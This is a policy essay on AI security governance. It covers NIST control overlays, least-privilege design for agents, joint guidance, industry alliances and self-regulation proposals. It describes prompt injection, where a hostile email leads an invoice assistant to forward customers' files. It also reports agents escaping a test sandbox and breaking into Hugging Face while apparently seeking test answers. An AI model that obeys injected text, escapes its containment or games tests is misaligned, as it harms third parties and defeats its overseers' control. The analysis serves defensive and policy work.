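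Two scenarios illustrate the use of predictive AI. In one, a company uses sensor data to predict when machinery will fail. In the other, an employer uses a model to screen job applicants' CVs and updates it after interviews and hires. Unlike the sensor data, the CVs come from strangers, some of whom have a strong motive to manipulate them.

The outline works out 11 controls and lists nearly 50 more as candidates. Five of the 11 are in the moderate baseline, so an organisation that follows the baseline already has them in some form. The other six would be additions. NIST proposed changing the explanatory discussion of the 11 controls but not the requirements themselves. For vulnerability scanning only, it also suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals that depend on the risk.

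Keeping a control's requirement unchanged and adding new discussion fits Pillitteri and Vassilev's view that the controls for AI will "largely be similar to those required for any type of software". It makes the overlays easy to adopt, because security staff know the controls and assessors have procedures for checking them. But a rushed assessor can read the unchanged requirement, skip the new discussion and approve the system as before.

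NIST's overlay assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. NIST asked reviewers to comment on this assumption and intends to revisit it. The outcome matters for smaller firms. A hospital trust or a federal department may well have the baseline in place, but a company of 30 people that has just bought an AI assistant almost certainly does not, so the overlay would add to controls the company doesn't have.

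NIST's timetable has slipped. NIST first hoped to issue a public draft of one overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, in autumn 2025, according to its question-and-answer page. In its January outline, it moved the date to the end of June 2026 for an introductory volume and the predictive AI overlay, with all five volumes to be final in 2027, "pending available resources". On 20 October 2026 the project changed its name from COSAiS to COSIS to comply with the president's order on "Super Intelligence". At the start of December the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had no draft of any overlay. After almost 16 months, the public has a concept paper, some slides and the outline.

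### One control, adapted

NIST's least-privilege control, AC-6, shows what adaptation involves. In the general catalogue, NIST requires an organisation to give users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", only the access they need for their assigned tasks. For example, a payroll clerk can see salaries but not the source code, and a backup program can only read files and write to the backup store.

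For predictive AI, the annotated outline adds models and pipelines (the chains of programs that prepare data and train a model) to the list of those whose access the organisation must limit. It also suggests separate identities for the training pipeline, the service that runs the finished model and the program that monitors it. In the hiring scenario, the service that scores CVs could read new applications and record its scores, but could not alter the records of past hires from which the model learns. If all three programs shared one account, an intruder who took over the monitoring program could also rewrite the training data, and the logs would not show which program had done it.

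Permissions should also change over the system's life. Engineers need to alter the model during training, but hardly anyone needs to once it is in use. NIST's entry ends with identifiers for the attacks that the control addresses, model poisoning and data poisoning. A security manager can use these to trace a familiar control back to an unfamiliar threat, which is one practical benefit of a shared catalogue.

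NIST has not drafted the agent version, but its general direction is fairly easy to work out, and it differs more from ordinary practice. Suppose the invoice assistant runs with the rights of the employee who uses it, as ordinary software normally does. One of the catalogue's optional additions to AC-6 bars chosen software from running with higher privileges than the person using it. The rule works because a programmer decided in advance what the software would do with those privileges. The assistant decides as it goes along, based on text that may include a stranger's email. The employee is allowed to send any customer's file to any address, so an assistant limited only to her level of access can do the same, and that is too much access for it.

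"Necessary for the task" also becomes harder to apply, because the assistant's task is whatever the employee asks for. It may need nearly everything she can access over a year, but very little for any one request. An adapted control would therefore have to attach permissions to each request. When she asks about last month's unpaid invoices, the assistant would get permission to read the invoice folder and save drafts for the next ten minutes, but not to send anything. Something other than the model has to grant these permissions, because a hostile email the model has just read could trigger a request for more. The email may still manipulate the model, but the assistant would have no tool for sending the invoices out.

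Limiting an assistant's permissions to what each request needs has drawbacks. A program has to work out which permissions those are, and if it grants too few, the assistant fails at a legitimate job. The hostile text might also end up in a draft that the employee sends without reading closely. The developer would have to build per-request permissions, the customer would have to choose them, and researchers would have to try to get around them. This control is a good argument for writing the guidance jointly, because none of the three could settle its wording alone.

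Other controls will be harder to carry over. For a control that detects unauthorised commands, the January outline recommends checking a model's input much as programmers check for commands typed into a database form. That makes sense when the input is a sensor reading. But a line in an email that tells an assistant to forward invoices is ordinary English, with no fixed pattern to look for, so the generative AI overlay will need different advice.

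### Guidance for builders and managers

Overlays mostly help people who run AI systems. People who build models have had their own document, SP 800-218A, since July 2024. It adds AI-specific practices to NIST's general framework for developing secure software. These include protecting training data and model weights from theft and tampering, and checking data for signs of poisoning before training on it. The document covers building models and integrating them into other software, but not deploying or operating them. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes an overlay for developers that would match these practices, and the agency's draft guidelines on preventing misuse of powerful models, with controls in the general catalogue. A developer could then meet both sets of expectations through a single list of controls.

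NIST's Cybersecurity Framework sorts an organisation's security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A profile sets priorities within the framework for a particular sector or technology, and NIST has written profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is the profile for AI, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and intended mainly for managers. Two of its nine authors work at NIST and seven at MITRE, which also runs NIST's new AI centres.

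NIST's profile has three focus areas. Secure covers protecting AI systems, Defend covers using AI for defence, and Thwart covers resisting attackers who use AI. Many companies face all three at once, so putting them in one document makes some sense, but a reader who only wants to protect an AI assistant has to pick out the material on Secure.

ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework* (2025) cites NIST for the figure of more than 6,500 contributors. That figure refers to the project's "community of interest", which people can join by doing little more than filling in a form, so it probably includes many who only read the updates. Even so, the consultation was long. NIST issued a concept paper in February 2025, held a workshop in April and further meetings that summer, and held another workshop and three online working sessions after the draft. It planned to publish a fuller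 public draft during 2026. In mid-November NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's renamed page, gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

The draft may have influence before it is final. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warned that regulators, federal agencies and people suing companies could come to treat the profile as the benchmark for reasonable care. Some advocates would welcome this because it would give voluntary advice force without legislation. But it also gives companies a reason to lobby for weaker wording, and it may reduce the candour that comes from having no regulator present.

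### Guidance across borders

Governments have also written advice together. The best-known early example is the joint text on security by design from November 2023, the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which CISA wrote with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and other agencies. AI companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, contributed to it. The text follows an AI system through four stages:

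1. In secure design, the maker works out who might attack the system and chooses a model and its permissions accordingly. For the invoice assistant, this is when someone should ask whether it needs to send mail at all.
2. In secure development, the maker checks its suppliers, records where data and models came from, and protects them.
3. In secure deployment, it protects the servers and the model, prepares for incidents, and releases the system only after testing its security.
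4. In secure operation and maintenance, it watches inputs and behaviour, delivers updates safely and shares what it learns.

An experienced software engineer would have recognised nearly all of this in 2023. The achievement was mostly diplomatic. Eighteen countries with different laws endorsed the same text, so a company selling in all of them had one set of expectations to consider. The guidelines contained sound questions, but because so many countries had to agree on them, they were too general for an engineer to use to configure a product.

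Later joint guidance covers narrower subjects. In May 2025, agencies from America, Australia, New Zealand and Britain issued joint advice on the data that organisations use to train and run AI. It covers three risks: data from untrustworthy suppliers, data that has been maliciously altered (poisoning), and data that gradually stops resembling the world the model works in. The third can happen without an attacker but can look like poisoning, so security teams have to tell the two apart.

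In December 2025, CISA and its Australian counterpart led the writing of guidance on AI in industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, turbines and production lines. They advised operators to keep people responsible for decisions and to make sure a plant can continue safely when the AI fails. Advice for offices does not transfer well to factories, because an error by a model that controls a valve can injure people, while a chatbot's wrong answer wastes someone's time.

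The next guidance covered agents. In October 2026 the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices cover incident preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Some are familiar, such as least privilege. Others reflect what agents can now do. The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes, to restrict communication between agents, and to watch for ways agents could copy model weights.

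These practices are only partly about AI security as most people use the term. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that no one, whether operator or attacker, told it to take, so an incident caused primarily by prompt injection does not count. Defences against the two problems still overlap a great deal. For example, a strict list of permitted network addresses limits both an agent that exceeds its task on its own and one that has obeyed a hostile email.

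### Standards for agents

Guidance on agents is difficult partly because agents from different companies have to deal with one another. If an invoice assistant contacts a supplier's ordering agent, each company needs a way to check whose agent it is talking to and what that agent may agree to, and neither company can solve this just by improving its own product.

CAISI, which had already tested how easily attackers can hijack agents, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards and American participation in international standards bodies. It also encourages open-source protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other, and includes research on agent security and identity.

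The month before, CAISI had asked the public for information on securing agents. Its questions covered the threats specific to agents, how far existing security practice helps against them, how to measure an agent's security, and how to limit and monitor what an agent can reach. Another part of NIST asked for comments on identity and authorisation. One such issue is whether, when the invoice assistant opens a file, the log should show the employee's name, the assistant's, or both. The separate identities in the January outline are one answer for predictive systems, but an agent that hands part of a job to another agent needs a more elaborate scheme.

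The AI search company Perplexity, one of those that replied, wanted tests in which the attacker adapts to the defences, models for delegating and limiting an agent's privileges, and guidance on designing multi-agent systems. A company would struggle to establish these by itself, because their value depends on other companies using them. They are also close to the subjects described as neglected in the case for public research funding, so a guidance project may have to wait for research that nobody has done yet.

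More than 400 people from government, industry and universities took part in a May 2026 workshop on incident management, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The resulting list of future work includes revised incident response guidelines, better evidence collection, more information sharing, and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. Clarifying responsibilities may be the most useful of these. When an assistant forwards invoices to a stranger, its developer can blame the customer's settings while the customer blames the model. A voluntary text could at least establish who should investigate first.

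### Too many texts, too late

Critics complain that the guidance documents overlap and come out after the systems they cover. The main American documents have different purposes and readers, which partly answers the complaint about overlap.

| Document | Purpose | Main readers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack catalogue, AI 100-2 | Names and sorts attacks | Researchers and authors of other guidance | Final since March 2025; draft successor open for comment |
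| Development profile, SP 800-218A | Sets out practices for building models | Developers | Final since July 2024 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Sets priorities for a security programme | Managers | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| Control overlays | Adapt specific safeguards | Security engineers and assessors | Outline for one overlay, January 2026 |
| Incident practices | Prepare for agents that act without instructions | Organisations that train or test agents | Issued October 2026 |

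Much of the repetition is also deliberate. NIST, NSA and CISA label many of their incident practices with the matching item in the Cybersecurity Framework, so a company that already follows the framework can see how much it has done. NIST plans to release the finished overlays in several data formats through an online reference tool. This should let an engineer look up the controls for one situation without reading five reports.

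The complaint is still fair from a small company's point of view. Least privilege is explained differently in the general catalogue, the overlay outline and the incident practices. Someone with an afternoon to secure an AI assistant needs to know which of these to open, and would not easily find the table above. The name change has made this worse, because the project pages now use "SI" while earlier documents keep "AI" in their titles.

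The guidance's lateness is harder to excuse, because companies are still waiting for advice on the ways a model differs from other software. They can use drafts in the meantime, and the January outline already contains usable advice on least privilege. Most of the controls are also old, so a company can limit accounts, log activity and restrict network access today with a catalogue that has been available for years. But those controls address the part of the problem that ordinary security guidance already covered.

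NIST's plan adds to the problem by putting the overlay for agents last of the five volumes, although agents can do more damage than a model that sorts CVs. NIST may have started with predictive AI because researchers have studied attacks on it for longer, which makes its overlay easier to write. If so, NIST chose the order that would produce a sound document soonest, but that document is still late.

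Wide participation may be part of the reason. The overlays have an open chat channel, workshops and several rounds of comment, but no public draft has been released. The incident practices, which list three government bodies as authors, were published as a finished version 1.0. Two cases don't establish a rule, and the overlays are a larger and more detailed job. But each participant adds both knowledge and time to the drafting, so advocates can't assume that joint guidance will be finished as quickly as guidance from an agency acting alone.

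NIST could reduce the conflict by publishing in smaller pieces. In August 2025 it added a few controls to its general catalogue without reissuing the whole document. It could do the same with the overlays, starting with a page on least privilege for agents and revising it as companies and researchers report problems.

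## The case for letting companies lead

While NIST worked on its control overlays, developers kept releasing new models, and their engineers had to decide how to secure them without that guidance. People who want companies to lead think this is roughly how things should work. They argue that industry should set security practice because developers have the expertise, the computers and the records of past attacks. In their view, government should bring the companies together, tell them what it knows about attackers and stay out of product decisions.

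### What developers have that agencies lack

If a hostile email gets the invoice assistant to forward a customer's files, the developer's engineers can rerun the attack thousands of times on the same model, try out a fix and send it to every customer that night. A government researcher would need the developer's permission to study the model closely, and could not change it. A developer with many customers may also notice, as no single customer could, that the wording that fooled one assistant on Monday has reached a hundred mailboxes by Wednesday.

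Kevin Frazier, who teaches law at the University of Texas, makes a similar point about government in an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the private body that polices American stockbrokers, and it often comes up in this debate. Frazier thinks that advanced models need heightened scrutiny, but that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks or judging what developers have done about them.

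Another argument is that advanced AI moves "on a different clock than conventional federal rulemaking", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, adds that AI companies already have internal safety systems. He wants independent bodies to set standards and audit those systems, and opposes a White House-controlled regulator. The administration also broadly prefers cooperation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

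These arguments are strong for finding and fixing flaws but weaker for deciding how much protection is enough, because the company that holds the incident records also decides who sees them. For example, a customer who is told that hijacking attempts "rarely succeed" cannot check the claim.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the heads of three leading developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all wanted outsiders to examine advanced models before public release. The serious case for letting companies lead is therefore that industry should write the rules and pay for the checking, with government ready to step in if needed.

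### The industry's own bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a small group for developers of the most advanced models, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum publishes briefs and technical reports on how these developers test their models and protect the weights. In 2025 its members also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another. This partly pools their incident data, although outsiders see little of what they exchange.

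The Coalition for Secure AI, which started in 2024 under the standards organisation OASIS, has a broader membership and writes more for engineers. Its publications include design principles for AI agents, a framework for responding to AI incidents, and guidance on signing models. To sign a model, the developer uses a secret key to compute a code from the model's file. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches, so a company that downloads the model can tell whether it has the developer's version. This check can catch a copy that someone has added a backdoor to, but not a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer signed it.

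Nvidia announced the newest of these bodies, the Open Secure AI Alliance, on 27 July 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, counted nearly 40 member companies, including Microsoft, Cisco, Adobe, SAP and SpaceX, along with the Linux Foundation. Members plan to find, fix and disclose vulnerabilities in AI products, and to build what Nvidia calls an "open defense stack for agents", a set of free tools for jobs such as establishing an agent's identity, isolating it from systems it doesn't need to reach, and storing models in safe file formats. Some older formats can run hidden commands as soon as a program opens the file.

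OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not on the initial list, for reasons that are unclear. All three helped to found the Coalition for Secure AI, so they evidently don't object to joint security work in general. A scanner for malicious model files is useful whoever signs up, but a shared scheme for agent identity is much less useful if the makers of many agents don't use it, because the invoice assistant would keep encountering agents it could not identify. Kevin Kirkwood, who runs security at Exabeam, told Muncaster that the major developers needed to take part. He also wanted the industry to agree who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions, which free software cannot settle.

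### Open models or restricted access

The alliance also takes a side in a dispute over who should have the most capable models. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, so one response is to restrict access to it. Anthropic released its Mythos model to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026 and announced an expansion to 200 on 2 June, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. The restriction is meant to give selected defenders time to repair important software before attackers have anything as good.

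Nvidia and its partners worry more about the defenders who are not selected. They want some highly capable models to be open, meaning that anyone can download the weights, run them privately and adapt them. A security team could then inspect its defensive model, retrain it on its own network's records and keep using it if the supplier withdrew.

They had an example from days before the launch, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Hugging Face's staff used an open Chinese model to repel the attack. They said that safety filters had limited the usefulness of comparable American products, presumably because requests to study an attack look similar to requests to prepare one.

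It is only one incident, and supporters of restricted access can answer that a developer can loosen the filters for defenders it has vetted. But vetting has to happen before the attack, and the 200 organisations with Mythos are a tiny fraction of those that might need help at short notice.

The case against open release is that nobody can undo it. A developer can close a customer's account but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Gene Moody of the software company Action1 told Muncaster that anyone who runs a model in isolation can modify or remove its safety controls. The alliance answers that openness should come with strong safeguards, rigorous evaluation and rules against misuse. This only partly addresses Moody's point, because the rules would not stop someone who has already decided to break them.

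The two sides also sell different things. Nvidia makes money when more people run models on its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic make money when people pay for access to their models. Their positions are closer than their arguments suggest. Nvidia itself called for both closed and open models in its announcement, and the two sides mainly disagree about how capable the open ones should be.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

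Restricted access is also the basis of the main federal policy. President Trump signed an executive order whose text appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. For a developer with a new model, the process would run as follows:

1. The agencies maintain a classified set of tests that measure how capable AI models are in cyber operations, and they set a threshold.
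2. The developer asks whether its unfinished model crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.
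5. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses. It needs no licence, and the order expressly rules out using these provisions to create one.

The 30 days come before the first release to partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October, officials could start work on 1 September, and everyone else might wait until December. Thirty days is the maximum. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 and that some industry officials had wanted 14. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that Trump had withdrawn an earlier version over concerns that it would hurt American competitiveness.

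The threshold concerns what a model can do to other systems. An assistant that any stranger could hijack by email would fall below it if the underlying model were bad at hacking. The order therefore does more to secure banks and power grids than to secure AI systems. It addresses AI security mainly by making access to unreleased models subject to cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements, since each person with access is another possible route for thieves.

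Another provision applies the idea that government should share information by directing the Treasury to form, within 30 days, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI companies and infrastructure operators may join. AI tools can find flaws faster than people can repair them, and several tools may report the same flaw to the same overworked programmer. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the scanning, confirm that the flaws are real, and decide which repairs are most urgent. A&O Shearman's lawyers pointed out two difficulties. Several bodies already share this kind of information, and companies' legal protection when they share it depends partly on a 2015 law that has repeatedly lapsed.

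Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* stresses that no developer has to take part in the framework. A&O Shearman thought participation might become nearly compulsory in practice, because a developer that stayed out would risk damage to its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds. Morrison Foerster noted that a developer that engages early can build credibility with the security agencies and help shape the network of partners.

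The deadline for the framework was 1 August, and the order left agencies to decide much of its content. The order doesn't give criteria for choosing trusted partners, for example. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot check whether the NSA sets the threshold sensibly or applies it evenly. The European Union, by contrast, publishes the criteria for its risk categories. According to Axios, fears about cyber attacks led officials to improvise regulation twice by mid-July, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company might reasonably prefer a written rule to improvised decisions.

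### The Accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding", with "four layers of controls and auditing". According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that under these layers companies would have strong internal controls and ways to detect problems, and would review their own risks. Outside auditors and evaluators would then examine each company, and its board would independently review the auditors' reports.

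The signers and some of their supporters disagreed about how much the Accord had settled. Amodei called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. The text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. It also encourages the companies to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", but White House encouragement doesn't exempt them from competition law.

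On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and none of its four leaders comes from CISA. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

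The members did agree to commission a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). If it works, officials would see at least some of the incident data that companies now keep to themselves. The leaders warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification, but set no penalty for it.

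The Accord had no deadlines until early December, when the six companies agreed to some with the task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

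The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards, and there is no deadline for completing the audit. Each company also writes its own standards, whereas a financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules the company did not write. Under these commitments, six auditors could check six companies against six different sets of rules and approve them all. The companies could fix this by agreeing on one set, which is the idea behind a self-regulatory organisation.

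### Why brokers obey FINRA

A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that makes and enforces rules for the firms in an industry, which fund it. One example is FINRA, which writes rules for brokers, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses professionals and resolves disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit funded by member fees and operating under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator.

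If a broker sells unsuitable investments to pensioners, FINRA can demand its records, hold a hearing and fine it. If the conduct is bad enough, FINRA can expel the broker, which ends its business with the public because federal law requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals, and can change a rule that it finds too weak.

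The federal role has grown over time. The Cato Institute says the SEC went from "holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room", so that the government increasingly determines the rules while the private body does much of the daily work. This is a warning for people who like self-regulation because it keeps the government out, but the government's involvement may also be what makes self-regulation effective.

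Hassabis proposed an AI body on this pattern on 14 July 2026, and Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he hoped to have it running before the end of the year. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities, including hacking and deception. Taking part would be voluntary at first but, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, would later become a condition of selling in the United States. By the time he proposed this, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported, the administration was considering a similar plan. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, saw support building.

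| | FINRA | The Accord | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly all brokers that serve the public, by law | Six companies, by choice | Developers of advanced models, by choice at first |
| Who writes the rules | FINRA, with SEC approval | Each company, perhaps jointly later | The new body |
| Who checks | FINRA's own examiners | An auditor that the company hires, then its board | The new body, before release |
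| What happens to a firm that fails | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | No stated penalty | Eventually, no access to the American market |

Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, expects the task force to let the six companies set up such a body. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* notes that Clayton knows the model well because he once chaired the SEC.

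FINRA's powers still depend on somebody noticing the wrongdoing. Neither FINRA nor the SEC uncovered Bernard Madoff's fraud, which early newspaper reports put at $50 billion. *Self-Regulation of the Retail Securities Markets* (Irwin, 2012) discusses the case. An AI body would find problems harder to notice because researchers have no settled way to measure how well a model resists attack, whereas a bank statement has an agreed meaning. A model that passes a test in March may also behave differently after an update in April.

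### Would members only write rules they already meet?

Critics suspect that companies will choose standards that place no burden on them. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that many new AI security initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments step in. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulation but warns against a system that benefits a few incumbents at the public's expense.

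Suppose six developers each run the same 100 hijacking attacks on their own assistants, and the attacks succeed 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 times. The developers then vote on how many successful attacks to allow for any product. If all six must agree, the developer with 40 can block any lower limit, and nobody has to improve. If four votes are enough, the four developers with the lowest counts can set the limit at 20. The other two must then improve, and the four have a commercial reason to require it.

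So the objection is too sweeping. Rivals sometimes want strict rules for one another, and even the limit of 40 has some value, because it stops a company under pressure from releasing a product that fails 60 times. But none of the four companies in the majority has to change anything. The members would have little reason to choose a limit of 5, even if the customers who bear the losses would gladly pay for it, because those customers have no vote. A rule that required no change from most of the incumbents would also shut out a newcomer whose product fails 25 times.

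The Accord is closer to the unanimous case, since any of the six can refuse a standard and leaving carries no stated penalty. Its first deadlines fit the critics' prediction fairly well. If Gadinis is right that the companies already have internal safety systems, most of them would have to do little to keep a promise to form a safety team. Having an outside auditor and a board committee could require more of them, depending on what the auditor and committee are allowed to see and publish.

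Defenders reply that every form of regulation is open to industry influence. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a summary of a proposal published by Lawfare, argues that technology companies already shape AI policy through opaque lobbying. A self-regulatory body would replace some of this lobbying with a formal public process in which the government and outsiders have defined roles. Industry fees would also let it pay market salaries, which the government cannot do. This is an advantage because few people can test advanced models well.

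The fees create their own conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the ratings proved far too generous. FINRA addresses this by having more public governors than industry ones on its board, though critics worry that the public members' own interests can shift over time. The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose three authors include NIST's former chief AI adviser, instead suggests that companies pay for shared testing equipment, while the people who define "safe" and "tested" are paid only from neutral funds. In the six-company vote, the companies being tested would no longer choose the limit, but they would still provide computers and engineers.

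Such a body would also need access that a developer cannot withdraw. Evaluators now see models at each company's discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. FINRA does not need a broker's permission, because Congress gave self-regulation in finance a legal basis. Hassabis's plan to make testing a condition of selling in the United States would need a similar legal basis, which the June order explicitly does not provide.

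## The case for making security requirements binding

Advocates of binding requirements argue that companies can ignore research, joint guidance and industry standards when following them costs too much. They want a legislature, a court or a large customer to make some of this advice mandatory, with a penalty for neglecting it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, take a similar view of AI safety in general. According to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*, they maintain that safety cannot rest on self-regulation alone because commercial pressure favours speed over caution.

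### Why the careful company loses

Suppose two companies sell nearly identical invoice assistants for $100 a year per user. One spends $15 of that on limiting the assistant's permissions and testing it against hostile emails. The other skips these precautions and cuts its price to $90. A customer who tries both sees the same reminders and drafts, so she buys the cheaper one. The careful company then has to lose sales or stop spending the $15. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in the used-car market in 1970. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will not pay extra for a good one, so the owners of good cars stop selling.

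Published test results might help customers tell the two assistants apart, but they would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the precautions prevent $25 of losses per user each year, $10 for the customer and $15 for the customer's clients, whose bank details are in the invoices. Even a fully informed customer would pay only $10 extra for precautions that cost $15. A rule that bound both sellers would cost $15 per user and save $25, and neither seller could undercut the other by skipping the precautions.

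The same arithmetic can show that a rule would be wasteful. If the precautions prevented only $8 of losses per user, the rule would make every seller spend $7 more per user than the precautions saved. Advocates therefore have to show both that the market neglects a known precaution and that the precaution works.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Advocates of liability now cite a case that harmed a third party. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when its agents got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described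 in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint also alleges that agents escaped OpenAI's control during tests more than 80 times, by the company's own admission to investigators, and that the public had heard about only 27 of these cases.

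OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He also offered to work with the attorney general on industry-wide safety standards. If every laboratory does have this problem, that supports a common rule as well as OpenAI's defence.

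Bonta is asking for $2,500 per proven violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted one violation for each of the 700 agents, the two combined would owe $3.5 million, a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting every customer who relied on a misleading statement would produce a far larger sum. Bonta is also asking the court to make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could matter more than the penalties.

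The case is a borderline example of AI security because no outsider attacked OpenAI's models, but a court could apply similar reasoning to a developer that skipped obvious precautions and let a stranger hijack its assistant. Liability can also cover conduct that product rules miss, such as testing a model that is not yet on sale. But liability comes after the harm, and a developer may wait years to learn what a court considers adequate care.

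### A duty in European law

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, usually its developer, to make it resilient against outsiders who try to alter its behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, tampered model components, inputs that trick a model and attacks on confidentiality (European Commission, *Article 15*).

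Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. A model that screens job applicants' CVs, like the one in NIST's draft control overlay, is high-risk because the Act lists recruitment among the sensitive uses. Handling invoices is not on the list, so Article 15 would not cover an ordinary invoice assistant, even though a stranger could hijack it with an email.

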